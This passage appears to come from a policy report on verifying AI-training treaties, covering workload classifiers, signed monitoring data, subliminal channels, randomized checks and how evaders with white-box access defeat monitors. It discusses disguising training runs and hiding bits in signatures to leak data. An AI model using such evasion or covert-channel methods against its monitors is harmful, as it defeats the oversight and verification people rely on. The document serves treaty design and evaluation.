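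A later Sandia paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, links two or more such channels so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. Forging a reading undetected would require all the parties to collude, and no data are kept secret from anyone. However, the paper covers only data manipulation and assumes that the acquisition system already works. Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, likewise separates confidence in the equipment from confidence that nobody altered its data. For a workload classifier, a valid signature shows that the signal came from the verifier's probe, but it doesn't rule out disguised training, which produces a genuine signal that the probe will sign like any other.

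If the classifier runs on site, letting the host read everything also lets it see the verdicts, which gives it query access. A device that sends only the raw signal avoids this.

### The hidden channel

Simmons also found a way to abuse the scheme. Suppose the device has two secret encryption keys, and messages encrypted with either one decrypt to the same reading. The device uses the first key to send a 0 and the second to send a 1. The host decrypts the message, finds the expected reading and is satisfied. The monitor encrypts the reading with both keys, sees which result matches, and learns one extra bit.

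*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery of these channels to 1978. The United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles were in 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. *Nuclear Command and Control* explains that a Soviet sensor in each silo would have signed a single bit, "full" or "empty". Ten hidden bits would have been enough to identify a silo, and the Soviet Union could then have aimed at the full ones.

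Some digital signature schemes make this easy because every signature includes a new random number. A device can try random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature encode its hidden message, which takes about 1,000 attempts. The remedy is a scheme with no random choice, so that each signed message has only one valid signature.

The host of an AI data centre would have similar fears about its models and its users' data. A unit that signed one verdict every ten seconds and hid ten bits in each could leak about 11 kilobytes a day. That rate is far too slow to leak a large model's weights, but it could leak a 256-bit encryption key in under five minutes. The host state would probably ask for a limit on everything the unit sends, including its signatures.

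### How test-ban stations sign their data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) monitors for nuclear tests with 170 seismic, 60 infrasound, 11 hydroacoustic and 80 radionuclide stations, according to its *Keynote on IMS Sustainment* (2025). Its stations and laboratories are in 89 countries. Each station's data carry a digital signature, and the CTBTO puts tamper detectors on the equipment enclosures.

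Signatures suit a treaty with many members better than a shared key. As Mukhortova explains in a poster on inspection data, a shared-key code uses the same secret to create and check the authentication, so any member able to check a reading could also forge one. With signatures, every member can hold the checking key, while only the station holds the signing key.

Signature methods also become less secure over time. Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues report in *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software* that the network adopted its signature standard in 1999. Researchers later found weaknesses in the hash function it used, and the keys became too short to leave a safe margin. The CTBTO proposed moving to a newer method in stages, and tested it at stations in Brazil, Paraguay and Ukraine in 2018. Existing signing hardware could run the new method after an update. An AI treaty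 would also need a way to replace its cryptography without replacing every device.

Someone also has to establish which key belongs to which station. *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, by Crawford and Chadwick, describes how an unnamed international monitoring body did this for countries that distrusted one another. The body had each station sign data as close to the sensor as possible and required several people to approve each station's key. If a device was too simple to submit its own key in the standard format, observers on site read the key from the device and vouched for it.

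People from the host country may still handle the keys. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, held in April 2026, taught operators nominated by member states to generate key pairs and install certificates. Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) lists another safeguard alongside locked vaults and intrusion switches. Analysts compare each station's signals with those from the rest of the network. A large explosion shakes the ground in many countries, so one false record would stand out. A training run produces no comparable signals at distant stations, so a verifier of AI workloads would have to rely more on the local sensor and its key.

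### Thirty unannounced checks

Signing protects a reading after the probe has made it. Fresh randomness can also make a disguise riskier, even if the host state knows every test the verifier might use.

Suppose the verifier has ten versions of a check, each based on different signals or features. The host state has copies of all ten, and its best disguise gets past nine of them. If the verifier always used the same version, the host state would choose a disguise that beat it. If the verifier draws a version at random each time, each check has a 0.1 probability of catching the disguise. The chance that at least one of thirty independent checks catches it is

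1 − (1 − 0.1)³⁰ ≈ 0.96

This depends on some versions catching the disguise and on the checks being independent, and a host state would try to prevent both. The table shows what happens when either condition fails, or when the host state gets enough warning to pause its training.

| Situation | One check | At least one of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | 10% | 96% |
| Warning lets the host state pause before half the checks | 5% | 79% |
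| Ten groups of three checks, with the same result within each group | 10% | 65% |
| 50% chance that the disguise defeats every version, otherwise 20% per check | 10% | 50% |
| Five groups of six checks, with the same result within each group | 10% | 41% |
| All 30 checks give the same result | 10% | 10% |
| The disguise certainly defeats every version | 0% | 0% |

Five of the seven rows have the same 10% chance of detection in a single check, so a test that ran only one check per disguise could not tell them apart. The evaluator has to run a series of randomly drawn checks on each disguise and count how many disguises go undetected through the whole series. If the checks were independent, about 4% would go undetected through thirty checks.

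Several measurements of the same job on one visit are likely to give matching results. Versions of a classifier can also fail together. Ten random forests fitted to different samples of the same recordings may share a weakness, and a host state that has all ten can search for it in private. Choosing among them at random would then add very little protection. A check of electrical current and a check of network traffic are more likely to fail separately.

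*Nuclear Command and Control* warns against assuming that five people who each miss an error one time in ten will together miss it only once in 100,000. That figure holds only if their checks are independent, and in the US Air Force in 2007 they were not. A crew flew six live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake. Handlers used an out-of-date schedule, the ground crew did not look through the portholes that would have shown the warheads were live, nobody at the control centre checked the identification numbers, and the navigator did not inspect the wing that carried the warheads. People had relied on one another's checks and had replaced the official procedures with informal ones.

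Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 3% false-alarm rate, a compliant state has a 60% chance of at least one alarm in thirty independent checks. To keep that chance at 5%, the rate per check has to be about 0.17%. An evaluator should recalculate the detection probability at that stricter threshold, where it may well be below 0.1.

Even imperfect detection can deter a state that must keep its cheating secret. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, uses a model in which a state refrains if the probability of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain from cheating. If the probability is 0.1, the loss would have to be more than ten times the gain, but if it is 0.96, the loss would have to be only slightly more than the gain.

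### Drawing from records committed in advance

Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes random checks on past work. A network tap in the data centre copies the traffic on a monitored link and reduces it to hashes. The verifier receives only the signed hashes, while the operator keeps the data. At any later time, the verifier can choose some hashes at random, and the operator must enter the matching data into an isolated group of computers in the same building. These computers check the data against the hashes, rerun the work and screen it for violations. The operator fails the check if the data are missing or do not match.

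The order of these steps protects the verifier because the operator has to commit to each record before anyone knows which ones the verifier will choose, so it can't prepare a convincing version of a chosen record afterwards. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of workloads a day. With a million random checks, the share of false records that could plausibly go undetected would fall to about three in a million.

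The design keeps almost nothing secret about the screening. The host state, the verifier and a third party would each supply computers they trust, and the results would have to agree before any left the building. The host state could therefore study the screening program. But the verifier could later run a better program on the old records, which the host state could no longer change. A disguise that passed this year's program would also have to pass programs that nobody has written yet, as the London urine samples had to pass a test that came four years later.

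Cankaya accepts that a state could secretly rehearse attacks on replicas of the whole system, but argues that it would still have to get through every layer each time it cheated. The state also can't learn from rehearsal which records the verifier will draw. The engineering is less certain. Tapping training traffic means either enclosing a whole cluster or tapping much faster internal links, and the proposal is a working draft that nobody has tested in full. A failed comparison may be a malfunction, but a malicious device could also fail on purpose to leak information one bit at a time, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree on a permitted rate of faults.

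### Four places to run the classifier

Where the classifier runs determines how much the host state can learn about it and how much the verifier can learn about the host state. A location that reveals less to one party often reveals more to the other.

| Placement | What the host state can probe | What it exposes about itself |
|---|---|---|
| In the chip | The whole classifier, on any chip of that model | Verdicts, if the chip sends nothing else |
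| Sealed unit on site | The unit between inspections, and its verdicts if it can read them | Verdicts, plus any signals still in the unit when the verifier takes it back |
| Signals sent abroad | The sensor and recorder, but not the classifier | A detailed record of its chips' activity, which the verifier can keep |
| Equipment that inspectors bring and remove | Whatever it may examine before or during the visit | Signals recorded during the visit, and what inspectors see in the building |

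Running the classifier **in the chip** requires the least openness from the host state, but it also exposes the most of the classifier to study by that state. Fresh randomness can still help, because the verifier can choose at random, from abroad, which chips must report and when. Random selection doesn't help against a disguise that defeats the classifier on every chip, and the host state can use unlimited private testing to search for one.

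A **sealed unit** makes probing riskier for the host state. It is a reasonable place for a signing key, which the verifier can replace after a suspected break-in, but a poor place for a classifier that has to stay secret for years. If the verifier loads the classifier's parameters shortly before each measurement and erases them afterwards, the host state has to capture them while the unit is running.

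Sending **signals abroad** lets the verifier choose a new version of the classifier after the recording, but it is the hardest option for the host state to accept. Sandia's *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes the Red Box, a device that lets a host review and redact monitoring data before passing them on, while the monitor can still confirm that the rest is authentic. Redaction would need a tight limit here because the weight update took up only about 1% of the recording in the hardest disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp tested. A host state allowed to remove 5% could remove the whole update. The verifier should count any redacted stretch as unchecked.

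With **equipment that inspectors bring and remove**, the host state never has months alone with the device. The verifier also chooses the day, the chips and the version of the test. But the equipment records nothing between visits, and if the inspection team needs a day to arrive, the host state has that day to stop training.

The host state will also want to examine anything that enters its building. Johnston and colleagues suggest a "choose or keep" procedure for the memory devices that hold their random tables. Inspectors lay out three or five devices, and the host picks one to install and another to take apart. This works well for random tables because each device holds different ones. If the devices held a classifier, the host would gain white-box access to it through the device it kept. Inspectors could avoid this by bringing equipment that only records and running the classifier after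 they return home. The host state could then examine everything in the building, but it would have to let the recording leave.

For secrecy, the best arrangement keeps only recorders and signing keys on the host state's territory. If the host state refuses to let signals out, Cankaya's approach is probably the better fallback, since it assumes the host state knows the screening program and relies on the choice of records instead. An evaluator should give a sealed classifier less credit than either of these arrangements.

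### Adding a classifier the host state does not know about

A verifier could also run a second, undisclosed classifier on the same signals. The host state would practise evading the known classifier, but the undisclosed one might still catch it. The second classifier could not be limited to cases the first had flagged, unlike the second check Apple kept on its own servers.

Published tests give only a rough idea of how much a second, secret classifier would add. For Rahman and Tajdari's white-box disguises, the lowest detection rate was much higher with a later version of the classifier that the evader had not seen than with the version it had studied. In Kimpson's comparison, the on-site classifier caught a disguise that the replica almost entirely missed. A secret on-site classifier would have added a great deal to a disclosed replica, but a secret replica would have added nothing to a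 disclosed on-site classifier.

A host state has good reasons to refuse a device that contains a program it can't examine. The device might have a hidden channel. It might also raise a false alarm, and neither the host nor a neutral party could check what caused it. The chained scheme in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* was meant to convince third parties as well as the monitor, which an alarm from a secret program can't do.

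Running the second classifier abroad, on signals the host state has already agreed to send, removes the fear about the device but leaves the problem of proof. The verifier could use an alarm only as a reason to inspect, and rely on what the inspectors find. It could also give a neutral party a hash of the classifier before any measurements begin. In a dispute, the verifier could then reveal the classifier to show that it had not been written to fit the accusation, although that would end the secrecy.

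Using the secret classifier also gradually reveals it. If inspectors arrive soon after a workload has passed the known classifier, the inspected state can infer that something else flagged it. The verifier can make this inference less reliable by also making random visits and by varying how long it waits before acting on an alarm.

The evaluator therefore needs two results for the pair, one from a test in which the team gets only the known classifier and one from a test in which it gets both and looks for a disguise that beats them together. The second result applies once the host state may have obtained the undisclosed classifier through espionage, a defector or repeated experiments.

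Averaging the detection rates before and after a leak can overstate how often cheating is detected. Suppose detection is 70% while the second classifier is secret and 6% after it leaks, and that it has a 5% chance of leaking each year. After ten years, the chance that it is still secret is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the average detection rate is 44%. But the host state knows whether it has the program, and the verifier may not. A state that has stolen it can cheat with a 6% chance of detection, while one that hasn't may decide not to cheat at all. Detection among states that cheat could therefore be much closer to 6% than to 44%.

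## Choosing the default assumption and wording the result

The same classifier can pass or fail an evaluation depending on how much the evaluator assumes the host state knows. The parties to a treaty should agree on that assumption before anyone runs a test, because afterwards each will know which assumption gives the result it prefers.

### Stolen from the verifier or handed over by treaty

Rahman and Tajdari assume that a developer gains white-box access only by stealing the classifier, which they call a "disaster scenario". They mention only one worse case, in which the developer also plants a backdoor in the regulator's copy and compromises the monitored hardware. If white-box access requires a failure of the verifier's security, a test on unfamiliar disguises is usually the right guide to performance. This approach is reasonable for a national regulator, which can order a company to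 accept a monitor without letting the company examine it.

Rival states can't impose such a monitor on each other. If the treaty lets each state inspect the classifier in full, the host state doesn't need to steal it, and white-box access becomes the normal case.

This argument is stronger when states monitor each other. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement between the United States and China in which a jointly governed secretariat compares records of chip use. If the secretariat also ran the classifier, its staff would probably include people from both monitored states. If one state wrote the classifier for both, it would have white-box access to the program monitoring its own chips. Each state could avoid this by writing a secret classifier for the other's chips, but then neither could easily show a third party that its alarms were fair.

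The main proposals for verification support part of this case. Scher and Thiergart tell readers to imagine the most advanced state actors, with physical access to the chips and potentially billions of dollars to spend on defeating verification. They consider many ways of classifying workloads from high-level readings "easily spoofable" because a state could accept training that ran 20% slower. They describe such a state's resources and access, but do not say that it would receive the classifier.

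Baker and colleagues favour vetted network taps and open-source security features. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) go further and propose enclosing each AI chip together with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. They want the whole device to be open source and auditable so that every party can trust it. The device keeps secret its private data and the key that signs its reports, and erases them if someone tampers with the enclosure.

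But that second processor would see the instructions and data going to and from the chip. It would not have to infer the workload from power or temperature, so publishing its program might do the verifier little harm. Publishing a classifier that relies on physical signals could do much more harm. These proposals therefore justify assuming that the host state knows the signals, the features and the method. Whether it also knows the fitted parameters depends on what the treaty discloses and where the classifier runs.

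### A principle made for ciphers

In 1883, Kerckhoffs warned against relying on a secret design for military ciphers. The mathematician Claude Shannon likewise assumed in 1949 that an enemy would eventually find out the system. Both could do without a secret design because a cipher also has a key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and if one leaks, its owners can choose another that is just as hard to guess.

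Researchers have applied this principle to classifiers for years. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, a 2018 review, notes that an insider could leak a model or someone holding a device could recover the model from its software. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still treats white-box access as the established assumption for robustness tests.

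Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. The table applies both conditions to four things a verifier might keep secret.

| Possible secret | Easy to replace? | Safe from queries? | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted parameters | Partly; old disguises may beat the new version | No, if the evader can build a close copy | The verdict |
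| Threshold | Yes, but only within a narrow range | No, if the evader sees where verdicts change | The verdict |
| Signing key | Yes | Yes, with a sound signature method | The origin of the readings |
| Choice made at the moment of measurement | Yes; it is new each time | Yes, until the verifier makes it | The verdict, if some choices would expose the disguise |

The signing key meets both conditions but doesn't help the classifier recognise training. The parameters and threshold affect the verdict but fail at least one condition. Only fresh randomness both behaves like a cipher's key and helps detect a disguise.

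Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, tried to build a key into an image classifier. Their attacker knows the architecture, has the training data and can see the output for any input, but cannot directly access one secret block. They tested only this gray-box case. A host state might open a sealed unit and read the block, so such a key would be only as safe as the hardware. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) makes the same point about open hardware, where protecting a private key becomes a problem of physics.

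Detectors fitted only to normal behaviour are even harder to keep secret. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) assumes that the attacker knows the fitted model exactly, because anyone who can listen to the same traffic can collect nearly the same data. The problem is worse for Kimpson's detector, which learns only from declared work, because the operator runs that work itself and can record the same workload to fit its own detector.

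Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore a sound rule for testing classifiers, but their designers can't fully satisfy it. Without a replaceable key, a fully disclosed classifier can rely only on the physical difference between training and permitted work, and the white-box test measures how well it uses that difference. Secrecy can still help, and *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) treats it as a complement to secure design, provided that the defender can justify each assumed secret.

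### Skill, doubt and time

A state may have the classifier but lack the skill to evade it. An engineer who knows the classifier's 300 decision trees may still not know how to rewrite a training program so that it is misclassified, and a disguise that works on eight chips may fail on thousands. A white-box test could therefore overestimate a state's abilities.

The error is more likely to go the other way. In Rahman and Tajdari's study, two researchers designed both the classifier and the white-box disguises. A state could hire 100 specialists for a year at $1 million each, and the $100 million total would be a small part of the budget that Scher and Thiergart have in mind. They also warn against treating what companies now do to save money as the limit of what a state could do. The difficulty of working at scale limits what the evader can do, but not what it knows. An evaluator can reflect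 this by giving the test team full knowledge but only as many practice chips as the state is likely to have.

Doubt can deter a state from cheating even when the classifier has a weakness. Suppose the host state has stolen a version of the classifier and has a disguise that this version would have a 6% chance of detecting. If the verifier has since refitted the classifier, the chance is 70%. A state that thinks a refit is as likely as not would put its overall chance of being caught at 38%. In Cankaya's model of deterrence, 38% is enough to deter the state if the loss from being caught is three times the gain from cheating, whereas 6% is far too low. At that ratio, the state would refrain as long as it put the chance of a refit above about 43%.

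This calculation depends on what the state believes. If the state can run the deployed version in private, it can remove its doubt before it decides. Private testing at Kreischa and in Moscow served much the same purpose for athletes. The verifier also cannot observe the state's beliefs. An evaluator should therefore count doubt as a deterrent only where the verifier controls its cause, for instance by refitting the classifier in its own offices at unannounced times.

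Secrecy also gives the verifier time, because regularly refitting the classifier in its own offices can leave a disguise several versions out of date. The verifier can lose this advantage if the host sees the updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that their device could require a firmware update every three months and block the chip if the update did not arrive. In the companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the device accepts an update only if enough agreed parties have authorised it. If the host state is one of those parties, it will see each new version before the device installs it. A verifier that wants to keep the advantage has to store the parameters outside the device. Replacing them often limits the damage from a single theft, but a spy who is still in the verifier's offices may be able to steal the next version too.

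### How much doubt a treaty can bear

The most serious objection is political. A standard that assumes the worst about every state might reject agreements that would have made the world safer. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), which Ankit Panda wrote with James McKeon from their experience of nuclear policy, says, "Good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking and planning". They acknowledge that governments find this hard when the stakes are high. For example, fear of a Soviet first strike never really left American planning.

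In the test-ban talks of 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed inspections on each other's territory because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept and, as Daley points out, did not come from seismology. Each extra inspection also created an opportunity for espionage. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, though the two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed intrusive inspection.

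An evaluator should decide separately how much the evader knows during the test and how high the detection rate has to be. The parties could test against a fully informed evader and accept 40% detection rather than 99%, if other checks made up the difference. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a limited goal of this kind. According to Panda, its core purpose is the timely detection of significant quantities of diverted nuclear material. An AI treaty could likewise set the goal of detecting a training run before it reached 10²⁴ FLOP, and ignore smaller amounts of hidden training.

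A low white-box figure would still have political effects. Daley warns that domestic opponents can use remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance, and that each extra measure may expose more of the inspected state's secrets. A published detection rate of 6% could set off that process. The verifier might ask for faster current readings, and the host state might refuse because they would reveal more about its models. But withholding the figure would leave the governments to judge a treaty without knowing how its classifier could fail. A host state that had tested the classifier itself would already know its weaknesses.

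Comparing the classifier with the state's other ways of cheating is more useful. Baker and colleagues reason that a state trying to avoid detection would choose the route with the lowest chance of being caught. If the classifier catches 82% of disguised runs but the verifier would find only 30% of secret data centres, the state would build a secret data centre. Raising the classifier's rate to 95% would not change that choice. Baker and colleagues add that this reasoning does not cover a state that combines small violations on several routes.

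A state may well find it easier to use secret facilities than to fool the classifier. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. They expect searching for hidden chips to become unworkable before monitoring known chips does, as dangerous training comes to need less computing. A verifier that insisted on a near-perfect classifier could be using its money and political goodwill on the wrong problem.

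Scher and Thiergart set a target for verification as a whole, which should make a violation at least 100 times slower or more expensive. The published disguises fall far short of that, since even the highest measured overhead, 267% more computing, means a disguised run needs less than four times the computing of an undisguised one. Scher and Thiergart accept weaker measures if a verifier combines several of them, and a classifier with a modest white-box figure could be one of these.

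When a classifier leaves too much doubt, governments can also have the hardware shut down. Under the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, operators would switch off hardware that inspectors could not verify, and the verifier would keep checking that it stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as a reliable last resort for known facilities. A weak classifier therefore doesn't have to make a treaty unworkable, but it would increase the burden on compliant states, which would lose the use of their chips.

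The history of nuclear arms control gives some support for starting with an imperfect system. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control had managed. The preparation includes building an incomplete verification system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. Evaluators can help governments close those gaps by reporting them accurately.

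### Three rules applied to one classifier

An evaluator could adopt one of three rules:

1. **Full knowledge always.** The verdict depends only on the white-box result.
2. **Full knowledge unless a named secret holds.** The evaluator assumes the host state knows everything except a specific item, and only if the verifier has shown that the state is unlikely to have it.
3. **Separate figures.** The evaluator reports a result for each level of access and leaves the choice to the reader.

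The rules don't require the evaluator to assume the host state can predict fresh random choices, even if the state knows how the verifier makes them.

Take the invented classifier from the first section, which reads one board's supply current and uses a random forest of 300 trees. Suppose the treaty requires it to flag at least 60% of disguised one-day training runs. A test team looks for the best disguise at each level of access, then records 60 new runs of it. These are the invented results:

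| Access | Runs flagged | Detection rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 21 of 60 | 35% | 24–48% |
| Gray-box, with a substitute | 49 of 60 | 82% | 70–89% |
| Query, 500 verdicts | 55 of 60 | 92% | 82–96% |

The verifier is considering whether to disclose the whole classifier to the host state, put it in a sealed unit on site, or keep the parameters in its own offices and have the raw signal sent there. Under the third arrangement, the host state would see no verdicts and the verifier would refit the classifier every six months. A laboratory has already opened a sealed unit of the proposed type and read its memory after five weeks.

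| Arrangement | Full knowledge always | Unless a named secret holds | Separate figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole classifier disclosed | Fail, 35% | Fail, 35% | 35%, 82% and 92%; no verdict |
| Sealed unit on site | Fail, 35% | Fail, 35%, because the seal did not hold | 35%, 82% and 92%; no verdict |
| Parameters kept in the verifier's offices | Fail, 35% | Pass, 82%, while the parameters stay secret | 35%, 82% and 92%; no verdict |

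The first two rules disagree only about the third arrangement. Assuming full knowledge there would mean rejecting a classifier that might work well for years. Because all three arrangements would get the same score, the verifier would also get no credit for keeping the classifier's parameters from the host state, and would have one less reason to choose the safer arrangement. But the rule is simple, and nobody can get around it by overstating how well a secret is protected.

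Reporting a separate figure for each level gives the most information, but the figures are easy to misuse. A government that wants the treaty can quote 92%, and its opponents can quote 35%. Both figures are accurate, but the 92% applies to a kind of evader that would not arise under any of the three arrangements. Reporting them all makes sense in a research paper, where nobody knows how a verifier will use the classifier. An evaluator advising on a particular arrangement knows enough to say which figure applies.

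The second rule fits the evidence best, but its value depends on how strictly the evaluator applies the exception. The verifier should do more than promise secrecy. It should name the secret, check every way the host state could learn it, pay a capable team to try to obtain it, and set a date for replacing the secret. The evaluator then has to measure how well a substitute does without the secret, because a secret that the state can work around adds nothing. If any of this is missing, the white-box figure applies.

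Even a strict verifier cannot prove that no spy has copied the parameters. The evaluator should therefore report the white-box detection rate beside the rate that depends on keeping the parameters secret, so that governments can see how far detection would fall after a leak. In the example, it would fall from 82% to 35%. A government that could not accept 35% for the months before anyone noticed the leak should not rely on the arrangement, even though it passes.

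### What sixty trials without a miss can show

Suppose a different classifier flags all 60 of the disguised runs in a test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If it missed a share p of such runs, the chance of seeing no misses in 60 independent trials would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

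A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of runs, which gives 5% for 60 runs. With three misses in those runs, the upper limit would rise to about 12%.

The 5% limit applies only to runs like those in the sample. If the team tested six disguises ten times each, the limit holds only if the state picks one of those six at random. A state would pick the disguise that works best, and ten trials without a miss are consistent with a miss rate of up to 26% for any single disguise. To show that the miss rate is below 5% for each disguise, the team would need 59 trials without a miss on every one, or 354 in all.

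A seventh, untested disguise could have any miss rate. Even if the six had been a random sample of all possible disguises, up to 39% of the others could still defeat the classifier. They were not a random sample, because the team tried what it thought of first, whereas a state can search for something the team overlooked. More trials of the same six disguises would reduce the 26% but would not reduce the uncertainty about untested ones. Only a wider search can do that, so the result should include the number of attempts and the skill of the team.

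The trials also have to be independent. Sixty windows from three training runs may amount to little more than three trials. If the classifier always labelled every window in a run the same way, the upper limit would be 63%. An evaluator should count runs, and vary the model, chip and day between them.

### A model result statement

A result such as "82% accurate" leaves out most of what a government needs. For the third arrangement, a complete statement could read as follows:

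> We froze version 7 of the classifier on 1 March and did not change it during the test. Eight engineers with full knowledge of the classifier then attacked it for twelve weeks, using 16 chips. They made 3,400 attempts and saw the score after each one. Their best disguise mixed training with permitted work and made training take 80% longer. The classifier flagged 21 of 60 new one-day runs of it (35%; 95% confidence interval 24–48%). A second team of the same size knew everything except the fitted parameters. It saw no verdicts and made 3,000 attempts on a substitute classifier. Its best disguise, of the same broad type, made training take 70% longer, and the classifier flagged 49 of 60 runs (82%; 70–89%). The 82% figure applies only while the parameters remain secret, and it lapses if the verifier has reason to think they have leaked. At the same threshold, the classifier raised a false alarm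 on 2 of 100 days of permitted work (2%; 1–7%). We assumed that nobody had tampered with the probe, its link to the verifier or the recordings used to fit the classifier. All results expire on 1 December, or earlier if the verifier changes the classifier.

The statement includes who moved last because the order of moves completely changed the result in Rahman and Tajdari's white-box round. The disguise's overhead helps governments interpret the 35% figure in practice. An 80% overhead may be unimportant to a state with idle chips, but it could matter to one that hopes to finish before the next inspection. The false-alarm rate shows how often compliant states' workloads would be wrongly flagged at that level of detection. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator looking for covert training would accept more false alarms than a cloud provider that wants to avoid flagging its customers.

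The first team now knows the parameters, so the verifier has to count its eight members among the people who could leak them. The verifier could reduce this risk by giving the team one version of the classifier and deploying another, fitted in the same way to different recordings. However, the white-box result would then be for a classifier that is only similar to the deployed one, and the evaluator would have to say so.

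The two detection rates also go out of date for different reasons. A leak can invalidate the 82% rate overnight, so it should expire no later than the date the verifier plans to replace the parameters. The 35% rate is already based on the assumption that everything has leaked, but it can fall when someone finds a better disguise, when developers change how they train models, or when a new generation of chips produces different signals. The verifier should repeat the white-box test after any of these changes, even if it has kept every secret.
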